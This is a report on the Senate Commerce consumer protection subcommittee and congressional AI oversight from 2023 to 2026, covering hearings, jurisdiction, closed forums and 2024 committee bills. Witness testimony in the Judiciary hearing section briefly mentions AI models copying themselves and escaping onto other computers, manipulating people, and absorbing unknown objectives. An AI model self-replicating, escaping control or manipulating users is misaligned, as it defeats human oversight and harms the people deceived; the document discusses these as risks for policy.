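# The Senate Commerce consumer protection subcommittee and Congress's oversight of AI, 2023 to 2026

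## The subcommittee and how Congress divides oversight of AI

The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy is one of six subcommittees of the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Until 2025 the subcommittee was called the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security. It handles consumer protection, product safety and data privacy, and oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It is one of several Senate bodies involved in AI policy, having held hearings on AI transparency in September 2023 and AI-enabled fraud in November 2024.

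Senators have not settled how large a role the subcommittee should have in overseeing AI. Most people encounter AI as consumers, through a chatbot, a cloned voice on the phone or a company that trains on their data, and the subcommittee already oversees the agency that handles consumer complaints. But some of the risks that now worry its members lie well outside consumer protection. In a November 2026 letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, the subcommittee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), listed cyberattacks and biological threats among the priorities for regulation (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also complained that the Senate was moving too slowly and suggested a select committee on AI, a temporary panel for one subject, to work alongside the existing committees. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that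 Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, another member of the subcommittee, had called for such a panel in September.

### Jurisdiction, names and leaders

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025) gives the official description of the subcommittee's work during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). The subcommittee was responsible for consumer affairs, consumer product safety, consumer privacy, data security, international data transfers, product liability, property and casualty insurance, and sports. It oversaw the FTC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US Olympic and Paralympic Committee, the US Anti-Doping Agency, and some functions of the Commerce Secretary's office.

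AI is not on that list, but the subcommittee can address it through other subjects. For example, a company that lies about what its chatbot can do commits a deceptive practice, and a company that feeds personal records into a model raises a privacy question. Two of the subcommittee's five hearings in the 118th Congress concerned AI; the others covered hidden fees, data security and the safety of athletes. In the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), the subcommittee held another hearing on sport, the Senate Commerce Committee's *No Sure Bets*, about the integrity of competition.

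The subcommittee's name has changed often, and its remit has changed with it. In the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017), it also oversaw the federal agency for car safety, according to the committee's page *Consumer Protection, Product Safety, Insurance, and Data Security*. By 2020 it was called the Subcommittee on Manufacturing, Trade, and Consumer Protection and had taken on manufacturing and workforce development. Its name did not include "technology" until 2025.

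| Congress | Name | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2021) | Manufacturing, Trade, and Consumer Protection | Jerry Moran (R) | Richard Blumenthal (D) |
| 117th (2021–2023) | Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Marsha Blackburn (R) |
| 118th (2023–2025) | Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security | John Hickenlooper (D) | Marsha Blackburn (R) |
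| 119th (2025–2027) | Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy | Marsha Blackburn (R) | John Hickenlooper (D) |

Blumenthal, of Connecticut, had done the most to make the Commerce panel known, but he left the Commerce Committee at the start of 2023 and took up AI on a rival subcommittee. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (the Judiciary technology subcommittee), which heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that year. Blackburn, of Tennessee, provided continuity on the consumer protection subcommittee. When she became ranking member in February 2021, she promised to "hold big tech accountable" while rewriting online privacy rules, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Continues Effort to Protect Consumer Privacy* (2021).

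The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* lists eight Republicans, including Senate majority leader John Thune, and seven Democrats on the subcommittee. Ted Cruz of Texas and Maria Cantwell of Washington belong to every subcommittee because they are the chair and ranking member of the full committee. Blackburn and Hickenlooper still led the subcommittee in May 2026, according to *Commerce, Science, and Transportation* from the legislative data site POPVOX.

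Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee in November 2026 and will leave the Senate in January (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic member of the subcommittee, won the governorship of Minnesota. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. The next subcommittee chair will therefore be a Democrat.

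### What a subcommittee can do

Senate rules let committees and subcommittees meet and hold hearings both when the Senate is in session and during its recesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* (2018). A hearing puts witnesses' claims on a public record that staff can use when they draft bills. Senators continue their questioning in writing afterwards. The Senate Commerce Committee did not publish the printed record of the September 2023 hearing, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, until 2025. It includes the witnesses' answers to written questions from six senators and statements from think tanks that did not testify.

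Members can also write to companies and agencies. In April 2023, Hickenlooper and Blackburn asked technology companies how they were using federal guidance on AI risk. On the day of the September hearing, Hickenlooper and Thune wrote to the White House science office urging federal standards to help consumers identify AI-generated content. Such letters do not require the recipient to change anything. When they work, it is because companies would rather answer a senator than explain publicly why they didn't, and because agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and powers.

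A hearing that Blumenthal chaired on October 5, 2021, showed how much attention the subcommittee can draw. The witness, Frances Haugen, was a former Facebook product manager who had given internal company documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and *The Wall Street Journal*. She told the senators that the platform harmed young users' mental health and helped dangerous misinformation spread. Members of both parties, including Blumenthal and Blackburn, praised her testimony. The subcommittee drew this attention without any special power because it had a witness with inside knowledge and supporting documents, a subject that parents cared about, and a chair and ranking member who agreed.

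A subcommittee can do little more than this on its own. It cannot write regulations or fine companies; agencies such as the FTC have those powers, within the limits of the laws Congress has passed. Only the parent committee can report a bill to the Senate. The committee may first send the bill to a subcommittee for study and a report, according to THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former legislative website. The subcommittee then reports back to the committee.

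### From a hearing to a law

In February 2022, Blumenthal and Blackburn followed the Haugen hearing with a bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill's history shows how many people have to agree before a successful hearing leads to a law.

When a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to a committee, normally based on the bill's main subject. How a bill is drafted can therefore affect which committee gets it. A bill that gives the FTC new duties will tend to go to Commerce, and one that creates a new crime will tend to go to Judiciary, but not always. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill to punish the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, went to Commerce in the 118th Congress despite its criminal penalties.

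The chair of the full committee then has the main say over which bills get a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the whole Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024). A third of the members must attend for the committee to do business, and a majority must be physically present for the vote to report the bill. The present full committee has 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats, so it needs ten senators to do business and fifteen to report a bill. If no Democrats attend, every Republican must be there for that vote. The yes votes cast in person must also outnumber all the no votes, including those that absent members cast by proxy. The committee's amendments to a referred bill are recommendations, which the Senate may adopt or reject.

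On the Senate floor, a bill that nobody opposes can pass in moments by unanimous consent. If any senator objects, ending debate usually takes 60 votes. The House must then pass the same text. If it passes a different version, the two chambers can trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both chambers that works out a common version. The president then signs or vetoes the bill.

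In the 118th Congress, the full committee reported the Kids Online Safety Act and a companion bill on children's privacy. The Senate combined the two bills and passed them 91 to 3 in July 2024. The House held no floor vote on the package before the Congress ended in January 2025. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors had to start again. More than three years had passed without a law, despite a well-known hearing and agreement between the subcommittee's leaders.

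This outcome was common. The Senate Commerce Committee counted 501 bills referred to it in the 118th Congress. About 60 of them went to the floor, with or without a committee report, and seven of those became law on their own. Far more, about 60 of the 501, became law in whole or in part inside other legislation. For example, Cantwell, who then chaired the full committee, got a $3.08 billion program for replacing Chinese telecommunications equipment enacted as part of the annual defense bill. Counting only the bills that passed under their own titles therefore misses much of what the committee achieved, and the same caution applies to AI. It also means that party leaders and the negotiators of a large bill often make the final decision, rather than the subcommittee that held the hearing.

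### Which committees claim AI

The Senate's Rule XXV assigns subjects to committees, and it gives Commerce nineteen, from the Coast Guard to sports. Cruz has put the committee's reach at "forty percent of the economy." AI is not among the nineteen subjects, but several cover parts of it: interstate commerce, communications, the regulation of consumer products and services, research and policy in science and technology, and "standards and measurement." The entry on consumer products excludes credit, financial services and housing, so an AI system that decides who gets a mortgage falls largely to the Banking Committee.

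Oversight of AI standards and measurement involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory and standards agency within the Commerce Department. The full committee claims oversight of NIST, which is not on the consumer protection subcommittee's own list of agencies. Hickenlooper and Blackburn still based much of their early AI work on a NIST document.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had told it to write one. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern," an organization sets its policies and decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under "map," it works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. Under "measure," it tests the system for qualities such as reliability, security and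 bias. Under "manage," it decides which risks to deal with first and how, which can include not deploying the system. A hospital that wanted software to rank patients by urgency would name a responsible official, identify the patients whom a wrong ranking would endanger, check the error rates for different groups, and then set conditions for use or drop the plan. The framework sets no passing score, and NIST does not certify anyone against it and cannot punish a company that ignores it. Hickenlooper said at the September 2023 hearing that companies' replies to his April letter showed the framework was helping them build in accountability and fairness. The replies are weak evidence that the guidance changed the companies' conduct, because they were the companies' own accounts of it.

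Judiciary handles civil liberties, criminal law, copyright and antitrust, and through them the question of whether people harmed by an AI system can sue its maker. Its work overlaps with Commerce's in at least two areas, competition and privacy. Judiciary handles antitrust law, but Commerce oversees the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce it. On privacy, Blackburn, who sat on both committees, told the September 2023 hearing that everyone at Judiciary's AI hearings had mentioned the need for a federal standard. Blackburn added that Judiciary's human rights subcommittee had heard testimony earlier that year on China's use of AI for surveillance.

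The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs oversees the government's own use of AI. It is responsible for how federal agencies are organized and managed, and therefore for the rules on how they buy and use AI, for instance to screen travelers or process benefit claims. Its subject is narrower than the other two committees', but Congress can set rules for federal agencies without first deciding how to regulate an industry.

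Dividing AI oversight among committees has some merit. Fraud, copyright and government purchasing call for different expertise, and if one chair will not take up a bill, another may. But no single committee can write a general AI law without entering other committees' jurisdictions, and each of those committees' chairs has a reason to slow the bill down.

The House divides oversight of AI differently. The counterpart of the Senate Commerce Committee is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, whose consumer subcommittee had a very similar remit in 2020. According to its page *Consumer Protection & Commerce*, it covered the FTC, privacy, data security and product safety, as well as motor vehicle safety. Bills on NIST, however, go to the House science committee, so a Senate Commerce bill that dealt with both the FTC and NIST could need the consent of two House chairs. Agreement can take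 a long time even where the remits match, as with privacy law. Blackburn said in 2023 that she had been working toward a comprehensive federal privacy law for a decade. On June 3, 2026, the House subcommittee, now called Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, held a hearing on proposals for one, according to POPVOX's *Committee on Energy and Commerce*.

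## The open hearings of 2023 in Judiciary and Commerce

On the afternoon of September 12, 2023, two Senate subcommittees opened hearings on AI within two minutes of each other. The Judiciary technology subcommittee discussed whether companies should need a federal license to build the most powerful AI models. In a neighboring building, the consumer protection subcommittee discussed what companies should disclose about the AI products that people already used. Klobuchar belonged to both subcommittees and questioned the Commerce witnesses by video. The Judiciary senators were holding their third hearing since May and already had an outline for a law.

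### The Judiciary hearings and the case for licensing

Blumenthal ran the Judiciary series with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's ranking member. Blumenthal opened the series on May 16 by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had generated the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

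Senators repeatedly raised the risk of deception, especially in elections. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was one of his greatest concerns, though Blumenthal said his "biggest nightmare" was mass unemployment.

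John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI methods, proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, followed by monitoring by an agency that could recall products.

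The third witness, Christina Montgomery, was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies with high-risk systems would have to carry out impact assessments, which are documented reviews of the harm a system could do and the steps taken to reduce it. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. Chris Coons of Delaware replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

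Mazie Hirono of Hawaii pointed out to Altman that Congress could require companies to label AI-generated images without a licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said licensing was for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, not for what models could do in 2023. Hirono then told Montgomery that it would be hard to regulate an AI tool by its use because the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud.

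At the July 25 hearing, the senators spent more time on catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described his company's six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon cannot be learned from Google or a textbook, and Anthropic had found that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of these, though "incompletely and unreliably." Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Anthropic was reporting on its own research, and Amodei's opening statement gave no figures. He said Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials, all of whom found the results disquieting.

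The other two witnesses worried about losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind current systems, said that human-level AI might be only years or decades away. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that developers did not know what objectives their language models had absorbed from imitating people. An observer who wrote up the hearing for the Effective Altruism Forum, in *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai x*, had planned to collect a few quotations on existential risk and was surprised by how much there was.

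All three witnesses supported testing by outsiders. Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before public release, with government security experts doing some of the testing. Bengio and Russell called for licensing, and Russell also wanted a mechanism to shut down systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves. Blumenthal said he had come to favor a regulatory agency that would also fund research into countermeasures.

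### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

By September, Blumenthal and Hawley had circulated a framework for legislation. Blumenthal listed its terms at the start of the third hearing, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) records:

- Companies engaged in high-risk AI development would need a license.
- An independent oversight body with expertise in AI would administer and enforce the law alongside other agencies.
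- National security provisions would aim to keep China, Russia and other adversaries from using AI to interfere in American democracy or violate human rights.
- Companies would have to be open about the limits and uses of their models. This covered watermarks, notices that AI was in use, and access to data for researchers.
- Companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public.

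Blumenthal wanted both federal officials and private citizens to be able to sue. He and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and he spoke warmly of giving state attorneys general a part in enforcement too. The liability provision built on a bill the two senators had introduced to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

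Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the plan. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared it to a driver's license, but said it could not address every harm. He thought the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess AI for itself. Smith also wanted a "safety brake," a way for people to stop any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid.

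William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less worried. He said that uncontrollable general intelligence was "science fiction," arguing that people decide what an AI system's output connects to and can keep a human between that output and any serious harm. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licenses, but warned that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development, so rules without international cooperation would fail.

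Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of the debate was about the wrong remedies. He called transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles "half measures" and said companies could turn audits and assessments into box-checking. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care on them, and ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. The other hearing, held at the same time, dealt mostly with transparency and assessments.

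### The April letter and the transparency hearing

The consumer protection subcommittee had begun its work on AI with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the subject of Hickenlooper and Blackburn's April letter to technology companies. The two senators also asked trade associations how their members were using the framework. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents companies across the technology sector, sent a detailed reply on June 1. BSA | The Software Alliance, whose members sell software mainly to other businesses, received a similar request. Each group then supplied a witness for the September hearing, so half the panel came from organizations the senators had already consulted.

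Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, praised the NIST framework but said it was not enough. She wanted Congress to require companies that develop or use high-risk AI to have a risk management program, conduct annual impact assessments, and publicly certify that they had done both. According to her written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, "high-risk" would cover systems that decide whether someone can get housing, a job, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or entry to a public place, but not a program that suggests a font.

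Espinel's testimony described a flaw that an assessment might catch. Hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed urgent care, and its developers had used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for future medical need. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. A company assessing the system would have had to consider whether spending was a fair measure of need.

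She also wanted the law to distinguish between developers of AI systems and deployers, the companies that use them. A software company knows what data it trained a lending model on, while the bank using it knows who was refused a loan. Each can reduce risks that the other cannot see. The distinction is sensible, though it suited BSA's members, since their customers would carry part of the legal burden.

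Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, said Congress should require developers to document where their training data came from, what rights they had to use it and how they had tested it for bias. An independent auditor could then verify the document, as auditors do with a company's financial accounts. NIST would write standards for uses such as healthcare, hiring and criminal justice, and an auditor would test each system against them before anyone deployed it. Krishnan also proposed a national team to record AI failures and spread fixes. Its model was the computer emergency team that the government set up after the Morris worm, an early self-spreading malicious program, disrupted the internet in 1988.

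Krishnan proposed requiring every AI model that produces content to label it, and its maker to supply a tool for detecting the label. He acknowledged that nobody had a good method for text. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organization WITNESS, supported content provenance, which is information attached to a piece of media that shows how it was made and whether AI was used. But he worried that an authoritarian government could use such a system to track down the person who had filmed an abuse.

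Gregory proposed recording how people make media but not who made it. He said labels on AI-generated content could be compulsory in some cases, but people who take ordinary photographs and videos should be free to decide whether to attach provenance information. He also told the senators that provenance information does not establish that a picture is truthful, and that visible watermarks are easy to remove. Journalists and election officials would still need tools to detect fakes, and most of them had no access to good ones. WITNESS also often saw people dismiss genuine footage as AI-made, with nobody able to prove otherwise.

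Rob Strayer, ITI's head of policy, wanted Congress to move more slowly. He thought it should identify the risk in a specific use, check whether existing law on fraud, civil rights or product safety already covered it, and legislate only where there was a gap. He supported plain notices telling people when they were dealing with AI, and "model cards" that describe a model's features and limits. He opposed any rule forcing companies to disclose source code, which he said could expose trade secrets and help attackers manipulate a system. Espinel told Congress, "Do not wait." Even the industry groups that the subcommittee had invited therefore disagreed on whether a new law was needed.

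### What the Commerce senators pressed

Privacy came up first. Hickenlooper, Blackburn and Cantwell all called for a federal privacy law in their opening remarks, and Jerry Moran of Kansas said it was "annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had not managed to pass one. Cantwell feared that a machine-learning system could deny loans to a group of people for years without anybody noticing, and she wanted the privacy law to include a firm ban on such discrimination. Both trade groups supported federal action on privacy in some form, but Strayer asked Congress to keep it separate from AI rules. ITI had objected to an earlier privacy bill because the bill's requirements for assessing algorithms would have covered far more than AI.

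Cantwell also described a family in Pierce County, Washington, who had received a call from a scammer using AI to fake their daughter's voice. The caller told them about a car accident and said a man would hurt the daughter if they did not wire $10,000. When Cantwell asked who should be in charge of dealing with deepfakes, Gregory pointed to the FTC's work for consumers, Krishnan said that Congress should take the lead, and Strayer suggested a key role for NIST. Nobody proposed making a single agency responsible, which Blumenthal had been asking for since July.

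The most concrete idea was to make federal agencies apply the NIST framework to their own AI systems, which Moran had proposed in an amendment to the annual defense bill. Espinel supported the amendment and the use of the framework in government purchasing. Krishnan had made the same recommendation in his testimony. The idea had some appeal for people who disagreed about regulating industry, since it would impose no direct duty on private companies but might influence those that wanted government contracts.

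Todd Young of Indiana took a position close to Strayer's. He believed existing law would address the vast majority of concerns about AI, though to apply that law the government would need many more people who understood the technology. When Luján asked about languages other than English, Gregory told him that many tools for detecting deepfakes worked less well in them.

### Frontier models or deployed products

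The Judiciary subcommittee heard nine witnesses over its three hearings, five from individual technology companies and four from universities. None of the four Commerce witnesses spoke for a single AI developer, and Gregory represented a kind of organization absent from the Judiciary panels. On September 12, Microsoft's president asked the Judiciary subcommittee for licenses. The same day, a trade group to which Microsoft belonged gave the Commerce subcommittee a list of proposals that did not include them.

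The hearings covered more of the same harms than their titles suggest. Klobuchar told the Judiciary witnesses about a fake voice call to the parent of a deployed Marine, a scam much like the one in Pierce County. Both panels heard about elections, copyright, bias and privacy. Biological weapons and loss of control were central in July but marginal at the Commerce hearing. Blackburn said there that she had heard many "doomsday scenarios" and did not want Congress to lose sight of AI's benefits. Krishnan did write in his testimony that his proposed response team should be able to handle chemical and biological threats.

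The Judiciary series offered reporters better-known witnesses and more dramatic warnings. Axios led its July 25 morning newsletter with Amodei's coming appearance (*Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing*, 2023), and Blumenthal noted that afternoon that many people were waiting outside the room. The July hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). These are signs of interest, not measures of how much coverage each series received. Senators' attendance followed a different pattern. The official records list thirteen at Altman's hearing, five in July, seven at the Judiciary hearing in September and ten at the Commerce hearing that same afternoon.

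The argument for licensing is strongest where the harm would be very large and the person causing it would ignore the rules. Requiring impact assessments would not stop someone from trying to make a pathogen, but before release a developer can test whether its model would help such a person. Release may be hard to undo; Bengio told the July hearing that once a company publishes a trained model, others can cheaply adapt it to a harmful purpose. But licensing depends on reliable tests, and Amodei said that the science of testing was "in its infancy." Developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely. Congress would also have had to create and staff a new agency, mostly to deal with systems that did not yet exist.

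Rules for deployed products could start sooner. People were already losing jobs and loans to automated decisions, agencies already policed discrimination and deception, and three states already required impact assessments for some uses of personal data. Hartzog's objection is serious, though. Under Espinel's plan, companies would assess themselves and certify the result, and a company can document a harm thoroughly without stopping it. Krishnan's auditors would have made that harder. Even so, the impact assessments would not have helped the family in Pierce County, because they covered decisions about people's eligibility, not a criminal's use of voice cloning. A watermark might help investigators afterwards, but it would be of little use to a frightened parent during the call.

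Congress could have adopted both approaches, and Smith's testimony came close to recommending that. Cruz, then the full committee's ranking member, opposed both. In a written statement for the Commerce hearing, he described licensing, a new regulatory agency and mandatory impact assessments as "extremely onerous." He compared the assessments to the environmental reviews that federal law requires before major government projects. He considered so-called guardrails to be regulation in disguise and especially hard on startups. Cruz argued that American internet companies led the world because Congress chose in the 1990s to leave them largely alone, and he accused colleagues of using "Terminator-style fearmongering" to justify a different choice on AI. He accepted that misinformation, discrimination and security were challenges but doubted that they required new regulation. He wrote that Congress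 understood so little about AI that "it will do more harm than good."

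## Closed forums, Commerce Committee bills and the fraud hearing, September 2023 to December 2024

On September 13, 2023, senators held the first of nine AI Insight Forums, meeting privately with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had testified to the Judiciary technology subcommittee the day before. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, organized the forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They hoped to write a bipartisan package of AI laws, which Schumer had predicted in July would come within months.

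### How the AI Insight Forums worked

The four senators first met as a group the day after Altman's May testimony, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Over the summer they ran three closed briefings for their colleagues, one of them classified. Rounds wanted senators to feel comfortable enough with AI that "it's not a boogeyman." The forums followed in the autumn, starting with a general session. Each later forum dealt with one area, such as elections, the workforce, or transparency and copyright.

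More than 150 outside experts took part in the forums. About half of the 31 people listed for the opening forum came from technology companies, including the chief executives of Google, Nvidia and IBM. Union presidents, the head of a civil rights coalition and researchers who study AI's harms also attended. Any senator could attend, but reporters and the public could not. The organizers later published the participants' names and links to their written statements, but they released no transcript, so outsiders can't read how participants answered senators or rivals.

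In May 2024 the four organizers, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for AI policy. Their most specific recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, and reach that level as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress had created. The group also supported more defense spending on AI but gave no total.

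The senators left the rules for companies largely to the existing committees. They asked committees to consider a law on what companies should tell the public about their AI systems, so long as it did not "inhibit innovation," and to evaluate whether developers should have to disclose their training data. They also suggested incentives for makers of cameras and generative AI software to attach content provenance information, and asked whether online platforms should have to preserve it.

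On consumer protection, the group wanted committees to look for gaps in how existing law applied to AI and make sure regulators could get the information they needed. Committees could add requirements for high-risk uses where necessary. The senators also asked for ways to deter AI fraud, especially against elderly people and veterans, and supported a comprehensive privacy law. They seldom said what the new laws should require, and a committee could meet the request on training data by studying the question and deciding not to act.

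### The dispute over closed sessions

The organizers said they chose this format because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction and the people who build, use and study it too rarely talked to one another. They wanted a candid discussion in which experts would challenge each other's views, and they presented the forums as a complement to hearings. Witnesses at a hearing mostly answer senators rather than each other, often in front of cameras, and a chief executive may admit more in private. But without a transcript, the public cannot check whether any of them did.

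In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026) call Schumer's choice a "consequential mistake." The two lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, and had written to him in June 2023 asking for open meetings. They argue that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and the public had no way to assess their claims. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data later failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because the press and the public understood little about the proposals or the need to act.

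They are right about the missing record, but their claim about the bills is harder to support. Blumenthal and Hawley held three open hearings with famous witnesses in 2023 and published a framework, but Congress did not enact their licensing plan either. The bills the full committee approved in 2024 had public texts and a public markup, and nearly all still failed.

The forums could reach every senator and cover every committee's subjects, but the working group could not amend or report a bill. Its roadmap, released eight months after the first forum, left most of the questions to committees. Some of the bills it endorsed had been introduced before the forums began, including the CREATE AI Act, a bill by Heinrich, Young and Rounds, with Cory Booker of New Jersey, that would give researchers shared computing power and data.

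A hearing draws on far fewer people. In 2023 the two subcommittees heard 13 witnesses between them. But the senators who run a hearing can turn testimony into a bill and vote on it in committee, and outsiders can check the record or add to it. Hickok and Rotenberg's group added to the record of the fraud hearing in November 2024 by sending the consumer protection subcommittee a letter, which is printed there.

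### Cantwell's privacy hearing and the July markup

Cantwell, who chaired the full committee until January 2025, put privacy law first. In April 2024 she and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have replaced the states' comprehensive privacy laws with national rules and let individuals sue companies that broke those rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Warn Senators AI is Upping the Urgency for Federal Privacy Law*. On July 11 Cantwell held a hearing to argue that AI had made such a law more urgent.

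Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that AI systems are good at finding patterns, so companies can use them to infer sensitive facts from data that looks harmless. In 2012, the retailer Target had reportedly used small changes in customers' shopping to work out which of them were pregnant. Calo expected companies to use such inferences to charge each customer the most that person would pay at that moment. He recommended data minimization, which limits the data companies may collect and keep.

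Cruz agreed that Congress should set a national privacy standard, but he rejected this draft. He objected that it gave the FTC too much power and that its rules on algorithms would help officials police speech, according to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024) reported that Cantwell told reporters after the hearing that she wanted to mark up the privacy bill and some AI bills at the end of the month. The privacy bill was not on the agenda when the committee met on July 31, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*.

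That day, the committee approved nine bills that dealt mainly with AI. The votes below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's own record, *Executive Session* (2024).

| Bill | Main purpose | Committee vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Voice vote | Did not become law |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data | 19–7 | Did not become law |
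| VET AI Act | Guidelines for independent evaluation of AI systems | Voice vote | Did not become law; sponsors tried again in 2025 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Transparency for consumers and accountability for developers | Voice vote | Did not become law |
| NSF AI Education Act | AI education through the National Science Foundation | Voice vote | Did not become law |
| TEST AI Act | Government facilities for testing AI systems | Voice vote, in a block | Did not become law |
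| Small Business AI Training Act | AI training for small businesses | Voice vote, in a block | Did not become law |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act | A public information campaign about AI | Voice vote, in a block | Did not become law |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Punish and remove intimate images published without consent | Voice vote, in a block | A new version became law in 2025 |

The public information campaign matched a request in the roadmap. The accountability bill was close to the subject of the 2023 transparency hearing. Its sponsor, Thune, wanted "basic rules of the road that protect consumers," according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), from his office. The COPIED Act, another bill on transparency, would have barred people from tampering with content provenance labels. Cantwell and Blackburn had announced it on the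 morning of the privacy hearing, but the committee had not considered it by November.

The committee acted at a poor time, just before the August recess in an election year. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), which used a slightly broader count, the law firm Mintz judged passage unlikely. Mintz thought Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress had to pass at the end of the year.

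### Cruz's objections

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments before the markup, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One would have replaced the entire Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell and Young led and both leaders of the consumer protection subcommittee sponsored. The bill would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was a new part of NIST that was to evaluate advanced models and develop voluntary guidelines. Because it was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a later president could close it. Cruz's amendment would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order and required Congress to approve major AI rules from the Commerce Department.

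At the markup, Cruz called the institute "radical" and said that White House political officials and people from big technology companies ran it. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed the bill that week, which Cruz could cite as proof that it served large companies and its sponsors as proof that it would not burden the industry. Cruz was right that guidance can become an obligation, for instance if agencies require their contractors to follow it. But the bill's standards were voluntary, and without them companies would keep setting their own. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell returned to the idea of a federal role in testing in October 2026.

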